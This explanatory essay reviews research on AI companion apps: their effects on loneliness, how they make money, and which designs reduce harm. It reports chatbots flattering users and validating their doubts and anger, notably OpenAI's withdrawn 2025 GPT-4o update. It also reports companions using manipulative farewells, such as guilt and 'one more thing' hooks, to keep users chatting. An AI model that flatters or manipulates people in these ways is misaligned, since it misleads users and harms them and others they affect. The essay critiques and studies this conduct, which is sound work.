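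These results also have limited relevance to established companions. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who thought of a chatbot as a partner. For such a person, the first two weeks without the chatbot might feel much like the losses that Replika and Soulmate users described. The French participants talked to AI because researchers had asked them to, and most had probably not been looking for a companion.

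### Relief that doesn't last

The best evidence of benefit covers hours and days. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. People who used a companion for a week also felt less lonely after their conversations. The relief seems real, but it is harder to establish whether it accumulates over weeks and months.

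Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested this in a preregistered study of students in their first semester at university, when many people are short of friends. Some students messaged a supportive chatbot on Discord, a messaging platform, every day for two weeks. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow first-semester student, and a third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

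The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or wrote in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot reduced negative mood, but only the students paired with a person were less lonely at the end.

The chatbot did worse even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead researcher, thinks it lacked reciprocity: "you never have the chance to give something back". Students were indeed more likely to return care and understanding when they were texting a person. But the human partners had other advantages too, since they could become real friends and were going through the same first term. A fairer test of reciprocity would pair students with a stranger they could never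 meet, or with a chatbot that sometimes asked for their help.

In the French experiment, two weeks of friendly conversation with a chatbot was about as good for students' loneliness as writing one sentence a day in a journal, which takes about a minute. This isn't evidence of harm, but the students weren't specifically asked to have personal conversations, and a small harm would be hard to detect in a study of ordinary size.

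### The appeal of a partner that won't judge

Some people turn to a chatbot because other people have just hurt them. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion on Mood* (2020), De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas arranged for participants to be left out on a social media site, then had them describe the experience to a computer. Some got sympathetic replies from a chatbot, and others were only thanked for their feedback. Those who got sympathy were in a better mood afterwards. So a machine can ease the effects of ostracism as well as cause them, at least for a few minutes.

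In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) examined why this kind of comfort might work. In one experiment, 600 employed American adults imagined arriving late at work and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They then wrote about it to a supporter. Everyone heard the same recorded reply, but half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI.

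| Feeling after the reply (scale from 1 to 5) | Coworker | AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the supporter's negative evaluation | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.57 |
| Stress | 3.39 | 2.97 | 0.37 |
| Negative mood | 3.06 | 2.80 | 0.28 |

In a second experiment with 1,099 people, Raveendhran and Foulk added a stranger from a support hotline, because a coworker might repeat the story or think less of the person telling it. People feared the stranger's judgment about as much as the coworker's and more than the AI's. In a third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own to a real person or a real chatbot, and again those who told the chatbot were less afraid of being judged and felt better.

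These experiments had no group without support, so they can't show how much the AI helped. Part of the difference could come from human support making people nervous. The experiments also dealt only with minor slights, and they measured feelings only straight afterwards. The first two date from 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. However, a 2025 survey of 199 people found that respondents still expected AI to be much less likely than humans to judge anyone harshly.

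People still thought AI might judge them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people in that survey rated AI's capacity to form negative judgments at 3.76, just below the midpoint. In the first experiment, fear of the AI's negative evaluation was exactly in the middle of the scale. Many participants seem to have worried about what the AI thought of them, though less than about what a coworker thought.

The low risk of rejection from an AI companion may also make its approval less valuable. If self-esteem tracks acceptance, as Leary's sociometer theory holds, a reply from a fellow student matters partly because he could have ignored the message, whereas a chatbot replies to everyone. This would explain why chatbots soothe people after a slight but did little for the students' loneliness, although no experiment has tested the explanation directly. It also suggests that a companion's rejection could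 be especially painful for someone who chose it because she expected it never to reject her.

### Does dependence build up?

The students in the two-week study showed little sign of becoming dependent on the chatbot. According to UBC News, those who had texted another student were the most likely to keep up the habit after the study, followed by those who had texted the chatbot and then those who had written in a journal. If two weeks of warm replies had created a strong need for more, the chatbot group should have been at least as likely to continue as the group with a human partner.

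An AI that seeks a relationship with its users may have a stronger effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* varied how strongly a model sought a relationship and recorded whether users said goodbye to it, which the researchers took as a sign of attachment. Relationship-seeking affected goodbyes only in the experiment with repeated sessions, and most strongly at a moderate level. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 7.5 percentage points. The researchers worry that each conversation could make the next more likely. The study provides some of the clearest experimental evidence that a reaction can grow with exposure, though an intention to seek companionship falls far short of emotional dependence.

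Dependence is difficult to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, but as a group they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Self-reported dependence correlated with using chatbots to manage feelings (0.35) and with being drawn to how a chatbot validates thoughts and feelings (also 0.35), but more strongly with frequency of use (0.53). Even the dependent group mostly did not use chatbots to manage their feelings, and respondents chiefly described constant use, convenience and handing over tasks. A survey that finds widespread "AI dependence" among young adults may therefore mostly reflect the use of chatbots for tasks such as homework and emails.

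### How much the user anthropomorphises

Differences between people are harder to study than differences between chatbots, because researchers can't randomly assign traits such as anxiety or age. At best, they can test whether a randomised treatment affects some kinds of people more than others. Most of the evidence is weaker and shows only that a trait and an outcome are correlated.

The tendency to anthropomorphise is the trait with the most direct evidence. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, users who anthropomorphised more reported larger impacts on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). This tendency also accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting to connect and reporting an impact.

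Guingrich and Graziano also calculated a score that reflected whether people thought the impact was good or bad. Users who anthropomorphised more reported better effects on their relationships, and the correlation reached 0.71 by the last day. Yet their scores on a separate 18-question measure of social health were no different. They may have benefited in ways the questionnaire missed. Or they may have felt helped without any change in their social lives, similar to the French participants who enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier.

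Some of the link probably reflects how people answer questionnaires. Control participants who anthropomorphised the word games more, perhaps as an opponent, also reported a larger social impact from them (a correlation of 0.33), even though word games are unlikely to affect friendships much. The correlation was stronger for Replika, so the chatbot may well have contributed, but a general readiness to see minds and meaning in things seems to explain part of the link.

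Similarly, in the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and were more socially attracted to it had higher emotional dependence and more problematic use. This is also a correlation, and people who already depend on a chatbot may be more likely to say they trust it.

### Attachment anxiety and rejection sensitivity

People high in attachment anxiety fear that those close to them will leave, and they often seek reassurance. Research that Guingrich and Graziano review found that attachment anxiety correlates with a greater tendency to anthropomorphise. It is plausible, but not established, that these people are therefore also more affected by what a companion appears to think of them.

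People high in rejection sensitivity, who expect rejection and readily see it in ambiguous behaviour, are plausibly more affected, but no study has tested this directly with a companion. The closest experimental result comes from exclusion games, in which socially anxious people took longer to recover. Someone who reads a friend's curt text as a sign that the friend has tired of her could easily read an app's curt reply after an update the same way. But she may also have the most to gain from a partner whose judgment she fears less. A trial could test both possibilities by measuring people's rejection sensitivity, then giving them either a reliably warm companion or one whose tone varies for several weeks.

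### Loneliness

Lonely people are more likely to use AI as a companion. The year-long survey is better evidence for this than correlations measured at a single point in time. CRÉDOC (2026), a French institute that studies living conditions, also found that emotional ties with AI were linked to loneliness and distress.

It is much less clear that a given conversation affects lonely people more. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, loneliness on the first day barely correlated with later anthropomorphism (0.03), while the desire to connect correlated moderately (0.40). The three-week sycophancy trial did not find larger effects in people with weak social ties either. Lonely people may be at greater risk simply because they have more conversations and fewer alternatives.

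They could also benefit more. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. People often join such programmes when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway, so crediting the chatbot with the decline would require a comparison group. The student study compared the chatbot with a willing human partner, but for someone who is housebound, the realistic alternative may be no conversation at all.

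### Adolescents

Concern about teenagers is widespread, but none of the trials described here enrolled schoolchildren. The first-semester students were the closest in age, and the chatbot did little to relieve their loneliness but didn't appear to make it worse. Milton and colleagues surveyed adults under 25, whose answers can't stand in for those of 14-year-olds.

It is plausible but not established that teenagers are more vulnerable. Peer acceptance matters a great deal at that age, and teenagers have less experience of other relationships to compare with a companion that always agrees. Young people are also more exposed. CRÉDOC found that 23% of French people under 40 had an AI that served as a friend, lover or source of psychological support, compared with 11% of the whole sample.

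By contrast, in the Cyberball study by Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk, older participants treated an excluded AI agent more socially than younger ones did. Younger people may find it easier to regard talking software as software because they grew up with it. But someone who feels nothing for a cartoon ball player can still care very much about her AI companion's approval.

### Mental illness

The evidence on mental illness is mostly correlational. In an exploratory analysis by Guingrich and Graziano, people with more mental health difficulties anthropomorphised Replika more. But that analysis fitted 20 predictors to fewer than 80 people, so it could easily have found patterns that were due to chance, and a more cautious method did not select mental health as a predictor. The wish to connect and general attitudes to AI were predictors under both methods.

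The comforting effects in the experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk may not extend to people who are ill, since the participants were employed adults recovering from a rude remark. Someone with depression might find it easier to confide in an AI that she expects not to judge her, and this could be a first step towards telling a doctor or a way of putting that off. To find out which, a trial would need to recruit people with a diagnosis, follow them for months and record whether they seek treatment.

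## What companies gain and lose from users' need for approval

How much a company gains from a user's need for approval depends on whether it earns its money from adverts or subscriptions. Its accounts show adverts viewed and subscriptions renewed or cancelled, but not whether users have become lonelier.

### How companion apps make money

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, published unusually detailed figures when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. According to MiniMax, Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025:

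| Source of revenue | Amount | Share | What increases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $11.2 million | 60% | Users who spend more time where adverts appear |
| Subscriptions | $6.6 million | 35% | Users who keep renewing |
| In-app purchases | $1.0 million | 5% | Users who want more than they already have |

Advertising has the most direct link to engagement, because MiniMax earns money when a user views or clicks an advert. With about 20 million monthly users, advertising brought in only about six cents per user per month, while the 1.4 million people who paid for anything spent only about $5 each over the nine months. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from its consumer apps doubled to $42.6 million, and attributes the increase to higher engagement and greater willingness to pay. That total includes a popular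 video generator, so it doesn't show how much Talkie grew.

Character.AI combines all three sources. Sacra's market research profile *Character.AI* gives the subscription price as $9.99 a month and estimates that revenue was running at $30 million a year in July 2025. The chief executive has said that users spend an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. In February 2026, a reviewer on the Google Play page for *Character AI* complained that adverts now interrupted chats, and the company replied that adverts help keep the app free.

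The following month, Character.AI announced limits on how often free users could regenerate a reply or prompt a character to continue. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users who reach a limit can carry on by spending an in-app currency, and that subscribers have no limits. A user halfway through an emotional scene probably has the strongest reason to pay.

Replika charges for intimacy. Subscribers to Replika Pro can make their companion a romantic partner and see "unblurred messages and photos", including romantic selfies. Blurring a message makes users curious about it, and they have to pay to read it. A more expensive plan, Replika Ultra, offers "elevated emotional intelligence and expression". Apple's Canadian store lists monthly plans at 10.49 and 18.99 Canadian dollars and a year of Ultra at 114.99. A subscriber who stops paying presumably loses the romantic partner, and could easily take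 that personally.

Long conversations also cost money, because the company runs a model for every reply. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax kept only 4.7% of its consumer revenue after paying to run its models and for app-store commissions, although generating videos probably accounts for a good part of the cost. A subscriber who chats for ten minutes a day and renews every month is therefore worth more than one who pays the same fee and chats all night. A company that sells advertising gains more from long sessions, provided the adverts earn more than the extra replies cost.

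This gives subscription apps some reason to let users log off for the evening. Replika even promises in its App Store description to nudge users to reconnect with a friend or go for a walk. But the business model does not reliably predict how an app behaves. In their audit of how apps reply to farewells, De Freitas and colleagues list PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai as the apps with advertising. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but Chai had a lower rate than Replika or Character.AI.

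### How approval gets into a model without anyone choosing it

A model can become flattering even if nobody at the company wants to flatter or manipulate anyone. It happens in three steps:

1. Users rate replies, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. If users tend to prefer "you were right to walk out" to "that may have hurt your sister", the reward model learns to give agreement a higher score, although nobody told it to look for agreement.
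3. The chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

A user rates the advice within seconds, before she has acted on it, so her rating can't reflect how it turns out. Other people the advice may affect, such as her sister, don't get to rate it.

Companies usually combine user ratings with other scores, such as whether a reply is accurate and safe, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets. In this invented example, two replies to the quarrel have scores out of 10:

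| | Candid reply | Approving reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, helpfulness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Predicted user rating | 5 | 8 |
| Total if user ratings count for 20% | **6.6** | 5.6 |
| Total if user ratings count for 50% | 6.0 | **6.5** |

Once user ratings count for more than 40%, training starts to favour approving replies. An engineer could exceed 40% just by trying to make the chatbot more responsive to its users.

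### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had also seen cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

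Besides complimenting users, the updated model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". These faults are worse when people confide in a model than when they use it for help with spreadsheets.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had reason to believe that users would like it. The company ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes a New York Times report that the standout candidate was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

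Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the other results were good. OpenAI released the model because of those results, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

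Choosing between versions this way can favour approval even if a company never trains on ratings, because a model that people enjoy tends to win the comparison. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* doubts that such tests had shaped models much by the time it was published, since each test only tells the company whether to keep an update. That is a fair point about small updates, but if the candidates differ a lot in how flattering they are, one decision is enough to change the model substantially. One such decision was largely why the April update was released.

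OpenAI is an unusually well-documented case, but its product is a general chatbot, and many of its users want correct answers. Training can reward those answers, which can help counteract flattery. Companion apps have less of this protection because a message like "I had an awful day" rarely has a correct answer. They also have plenty of feedback they could train on. For instance, when a Character.AI user asks for a different reply, she is in effect rating the first one.

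### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to refine its training and instructions to steer models away from sycophancy.

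These measures do more to help companies notice the problem than to fix its cause. Researchers told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that fully fixing it would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

Commercial pressure also returned within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising New York Times reporting, reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025. GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In October it strengthened GPT-5's safeguards, but it also brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities. A company can reasonably offer warmth without agreement, but this is difficult in practice, since models trained to sound warmer also agreed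 more often with users' mistakes.

### What manipulative farewells cost a company

In Study 4, De Freitas and colleagues examined whether manipulative farewells harm the company. They showed 1,137 American adults a single exchange with a companion made by an invented company, Companiona. The user said, "I'm going to head off now", and the companion gave either a neutral reply ("Okay. That's all for now") or one of the five manipulative replies from the earlier experiment with Jessie.

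Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would stop using the app, whether they would criticise it to others, whether the company should be liable and whether it deserved to be sued. The table's last column shows how much longer each reply had kept people chatting with Jessie than a neutral goodbye did. An asterisk marks a rating significantly higher than the neutral reply's.

| Reply | Would quit | Would criticise it | Company liable | Deserves to be sued | Extra seconds with Jessie |
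|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 | – |
| Restraint | 74* | 67* | 76* | 37* | 47 |
| Emotional neglect | 70* | 62* | 76* | 31* | 26 |
| Pressure to respond | 60* | 52* | 61 | 20 | 39 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66* | 16 | 27 |
| "One more thing" | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 | 82 |

Restraint and emotional neglect seem bad for business. Both caused large increases in users' desire to quit (*d* = 0.96 and 0.80) and in criticism (*d* = 1.21 and 1.00), and emotional neglect added the least time of any tactic. Promising one more thing added the most time, with no measurable downside.

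The ratings of liability are the least informative. Even the neutral reply scored 58, so many participants were probably judging whether companies should be held responsible for their AI in general. Answers to the two legal questions also agreed so poorly that the researchers had to analyse them separately. The higher liability rating for premature exit may well be due to chance, since the researchers made 20 comparisons and this was the only one to pass the usual threshold narrowly. Public opinion about who deserves to be sued is also weak evidence of who would lose in court.

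The ratings of quitting and criticism are limited in a different way, because participants judged a single message from an app they had never used. People who say they would quit may not do so. Someone who has talked with a companion for a year might forgive a clingy goodbye, or might quit after receiving too many of them.

There is a little evidence of real bad publicity. After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit. The post drew 25 comments, and a second post received 71 upvotes. People called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one was reminded of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. These people had each spent about 15 minutes with Jessie in a paid study.

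### Why "one more thing" may escape the cost

Participants wanted to quit no more after a reply that promised one more thing than after a neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this is because the promise's polite, positive tone hides the manipulation. The tone can't hide it completely, because participants rated this reply as significantly more manipulative than the neutral one. The more manipulative they found it, the more they tended to want to quit, so something else about the reply must have offset that effect.

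The friendly tone may be one reason. Another may be that a user who stays out of curiosity feels that she chose to stay. People tend to resist open threats to their freedom, such as being told "You can't go." A message that begins "Before you go" gives her a reason to wait without disputing that she is leaving.

The study's design may also have made this tactic look better than it is. Participants read the promise but never found out what the one more thing was, so it couldn't disappoint them. The neutral reply was also rather curt. The researchers had deliberately made it less warm than the goodbye in their earlier experiment, and some people may have disliked it, which would make any friendly message look better. With about 190 people per group, the study could also easily have missed a small negative effect. A fairer test would use a warm goodbye as the comparison and show participants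 a dull "one more thing" every evening for a month.

### Does competition correct manipulation?

Some people expect the market to deal with this because users dislike being manipulated, can quickly install another app, and will leave a company with a reputation for pressuring them to stay. Study 4 supports this for the cruder tactics. So does the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days without waiting for a regulator.

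The threat of losing users should matter most to companies that depend on subscriptions. At the prices above, one Character.AI subscriber brings in as much each month as ads shown to about 160 Talkie users, so a company would need a great many extra minutes of chat to make up for one cancellation.

The opposing view is that users prefer products that flatter them. When people tried three chatbots without knowing which was which, more than half chose the sycophantic one. HH also did well with users, and OpenAI's "Code Orange" followed the release of a model that users found cold. A company that makes its companion more candid may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

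Leaving a companion can also be difficult. Wu reviews research on why customers stay with a service that has got worse, which distinguishes leaving ("exit") from complaining ("voice"). People who can't take their data with them find it harder to leave, so they have less power when prices or the service change. A companion's memory of the user is this kind of data, which may be one reason few of the GPT-4o protesters wrote about switching to an alternative.

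Competition also fails to protect some of the people harmed, because they aren't customers. If a companion wrongly convinces a user that her sister is to blame, the user may be delighted with the app, and the sister has no subscription to cancel.

The evidence suggests that each view is right about different behaviour. Companies seem to risk their reputations when their companions do things users notice and resent, such as begging, grabbing or suddenly flattering them. They seem to risk much less when a companion is pleasantly agreeable or uses curiosity to keep users talking. OpenAI's reversal removed only the excess sycophancy, since its later GPT-5.4-mini still tended to side with users.

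If this is right, competition should gradually make companion apps subtler rather than more honest. The 2025 audit of farewells still found companions using emotional neglect and restraint, the tactics most likely to drive users away. Either the companies had not measured how many users they were losing this way, or they did not fully control what their characters wrote. Repeating the audit could show whether those tactics have become rarer and whether companions more often promise one more thing to users who are leaving.

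### What data on retention would decide it

The disagreement is partly about time. A tactic can lengthen tonight's conversation and still make the user more likely to leave next month. For a subscription, a simple formula shows what is at stake:

expected revenue per subscriber = monthly price / share of subscribers who cancel each month

If a companion app charges $9.99 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the company receives an average of about $100 from each subscriber before they cancel. If manipulative farewells raised the cancellation rate to 12%, that average would fall to about $83. If they lowered the rate to 8%, it would rise to about $125. These rates are invented to illustrate why a company would care about a change of two percentage points.

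A company could measure the effect of a tactic by randomly giving new users a companion that uses it or one that doesn't, then comparing how many in each group are still active and still paying after one, three, six and twelve months. It could compare more and less agreeable companions the same way. Companies already run A/B tests, so the main change would be to keep one running for a year.

The figures that companies and journalists have published don't show whether exploiting users' need for approval helps companies keep them. The report about HH concerns daily return visits during a test before release, which supports the view that users reward flattery but can't show whether the effect lasts. MiniMax discloses that Talkie and Xingye gained 51 million new users in the first nine months of 2025 but averaged only about 20 million monthly active users. Even allowing for people with several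 devices or accounts, most newcomers evidently don't stay. They may have disliked being manipulated, or tried a free app for an evening and lost interest. De Freitas and colleagues also describe companion apps as losing many users over time, and leave the effects of repeated manipulation to future research.

Even in a year-long experiment on retention, researchers would need to ask users how they were doing. A woman who renews because she enjoys her companion counts as retained, and so does one who renews because she can't face its reaction to her leaving.

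## Which product designs reduce the harm

Companion companies can program their AI to answer a goodbye with a neutral reply, such as "Goodnight, sleep well," that gives the user no reason to write back. This is probably the cheapest safeguard they have, and the evidence for it is among the best. In the experiment with Jessie, people left sooner after a neutral goodbye than after any of the manipulative ones. The wellness app Flourish shows that a commercial product can do without manipulative goodbyes. The change would also reach many heavy users, since De Freitas and colleagues found that goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest.

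A goodbye can also be too plain. In the four-week British trial that Kirk and colleagues describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end. Of those who said it to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. "Goodnight, I hope the exam goes well" is probably kinder than "Okay. That's all for now", and neither contains a hook to keep the user talking.

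### Claims that the companion suffers

A stricter rule would stop a companion from saying that it is lonely, hurt or afraid when the user leaves. Companies would lose little by adopting it. Of the tactics tested when users said goodbye, this one, called emotional neglect, gained the least extra time with users and made them much more likely to want to quit.

The main reason for the rule is to prevent guilt in long relationships, which no experiment has measured. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues offers indirect support. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, by adjusting its internal workings directly. The relationship-seeking versions simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences. After four weeks with them, people believed somewhat more strongly (by about 5 points out of 100) that AI really is conscious and has feelings.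 A single session had no such effect. Someone who believes this has more reason to feel guilty about closing the app. But these versions were also warmer and funnier, so the trial can't show how much the claims of feeling mattered.

A rule against companions acting upset when users leave could spoil some fiction. A user writing a love story with her companion may want its character to weep when the heroine goes to sea. A company could allow that and still stop the companion from weeping when the user ends a chat.

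Users may not miss the claims much. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who read simulated conversations liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions. However, people may enjoy this behavior in their own conversations even if they dislike it in someone else's.

### Less agreement, without coldness

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues directly compared a neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one. The neutral chatbot had small social benefits, but people felt less understood by it, found its conversations less helpful and felt less good after them. A company that made its chatbot less agreeable would be giving up qualities users notice every day, and few users would notice the social benefits.

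A chatbot can disagree with users without being cold. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions on tone and style, and changed only how they responded to the user's views. Designers have to work at this, because training a model to sound warmer tends to make it more agreeable, and people found Naveed and Fain's chatbot, which put accuracy first, less respectful.

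The research on rejection suggests that a companion can word a disagreement so that it criticises what the user did without judging her as a person or hinting that its regard for her depends on the answer. To the user who walked out on her sister, it might say, "You'd had a horrible day, and I can see why you left. I also think that last remark would have hurt her." This acknowledges the feeling without endorsing the act. The wording is a reasonable guess, but nobody has compared such wordings in a companion that people have used for months.

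### Refusals that blame the rule

When a companion declines to continue a sexual roleplay, the user may conclude that it has lost interest in her. A better refusal would state the rule, explain that it applies to everyone and offer an alternative. The companion could say, "This app doesn't allow sexual scenes with anyone. You haven't done anything wrong, and we can continue the story from the next morning."

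The evidence for this comes from general chatbots. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people gave 3,840 ratings of replies to requests that might or might not be harmful. They reacted worst to a flat "I can't answer that" and somewhat better to a refusal that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic. Of the ways to withhold an answer, they preferred partial compliance, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. In partial compliance, the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the specifics and never says that it is refusing.

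Partial compliance works badly for a companion, however. A user who asks "Do you still love me?" and gets a vague answer is left guessing, which is part of what makes silence painful, whereas a vague answer about explosives does the user no harm. An open refusal with a reason seems safer for a companion, even though it came second in the ratings.

Nahar and colleagues found that giving reasons for refusals also stops helping when refusals are frequent. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or give up when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a next step. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, makes a similar case for people in distress, who may experience a scripted "I can't continue this conversation" as outright rejection just when they most need support.

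None of this work tested refusals from a companion the user was attached to. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants played an assigned role and read replies written in advance, so they had little reason to take a refusal personally.

### Reminders that the companion is an AI

Some laws already require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, on the theory that people who keep this in mind will become less attached. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers who studied Character.AI users recommend that chatbots inviting personal disclosures make clear that they are not people, have no feelings and cannot replace human care.

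No published trial appears to have randomly assigned companion users to receive reminders that they are talking to an AI. The closest evidence suggests that such reminders won't cancel the immediate effect of approval or rejection. Labelling sycophantic advice as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, people excluded by what they knew was a computer still felt hurt, and everyone who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" knew that she was a program. Knowing this may still help afterwards. In the virtual-reality experiments, exclusion by a computer affected people's later behaviour and stress less than exclusion by other people did. These results also don't rule out a benefit from regular reminders over months.

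Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could do harm. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains, their opinion paper of February 2026 makes three main points:

- People who seek out a companion already know what it is, and become attached anyway.
- An isolated person may feel even more alone when told that her only source of support isn't human.
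- People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment.

The last point fits Raveendhran and Foulk's finding that people fear an AI's judgment less than a person's. The point about isolation is plausible, and users describe feeling sad at the thought that a comforting companion isn't a person, but no experiment has measured the effect of reminding them of this.

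Campos-Castillo also warns that a reminder might lead someone to think of death as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in their final message. One message can't show that reminders increase the risk of suicide, but it is a good reason not to send automatic reminders during a crisis.

The wording of a reminder probably matters. Most users already know they are talking to an AI, but "I don't feel anything when you log off" might relieve a user who worries that her companion is lonely without her. A reminder about the company's motives, such as that it earns more when users stay longer, might help more than either, since people who saw through Jessie's promise were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find the best phrasing and measure how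 reminders affect emotional dependence.

Existing products offer little guidance. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) notes that the therapy chatbot Woebot frequently reminded users that it wasn't human, but people used Woebot for exercises, not romance. Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users and proposes prompts that ask users to reflect on their relationship with the chatbot, but these prompts are untested.

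Until someone runs a trial, a sensible policy would be for the companion to say clearly at the start that it is an AI, answer honestly whenever the user asks, and avoid interrupting with scripted reminders while the user is in distress. Honesty is reason enough for the first two, even if they don't reduce attachment.

### Breaks and time limits

In August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long ChatGPT sessions. These prompts are a small inconvenience, but no published trial seems to show whether they reduce dependence on a companion. Session length may also be the wrong trigger. Milton and colleagues found that how often young adults turned to chatbots, and whether their use was changing, seemed to indicate dependence better than session length did. A prompt after an hour would interrupt someone enjoying a long story but miss someone who opens the app forty times a day for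 two minutes each time.

Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect support for firm limits. Their participants, most of whom were not companion users, became slightly less lonely during two weeks without AI. Two weeks after the break, they also reported using AI less than the comparison group did. But the usage records that some of them shared did not show a significant difference, so it is unclear whether the break changed their habits.

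Character.AI went further with minors. In October 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, it announced that it would end open-ended chats with characters for users under 18, and it did so by late November. In the meantime, it limited these chats to two hours a day, then tightened the limit. Keeman and Keeman describe the policy more loosely as a ban on users under 18. It protects teenagers from harmful things the characters might have said, but it also takes away a companion that some of them loved. To judge the policy, researchers would need to know how many teenagers turned to friends, how many moved to another app and how many lied about their age.

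Users may be less likely to take a usage limit personally if it comes in a notice from the app, visibly separate from the character. If the companion says that it's time to stop, the user could hear that it has had enough of her. The same goes for refusals and reminders.

### Encouragement toward other people

The review *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations* advises that chatbots should help users find human contact and make helpline numbers easy to reach. The aim of increasing human contact has good support, because new students became less lonely by texting another student but not by using a chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that part of the fall in loneliness was associated with more time spent socialising a week into the break. These studies didn't test whether a companion's encouragement leads anyone to call a friend.

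Encouraging a user to seek help from other people can easily sound like a brush-off. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines chatbot replies to people who mention suicidal thoughts and refuse to contact anyone else. Its coding scheme records separately whether a reply presses for outside help and whether it affirms talking only to the chatbot. One sample reply urges the user to find another person to confide in but avoids turning her away by accepting that she is confiding in the chatbot for now.

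In everyday conversation, a companion that remembers past conversations could ask whether the user ever rang her sister back. But for people who have no one to ring, such questions may be a daily reminder of that.

### When a company retires a model

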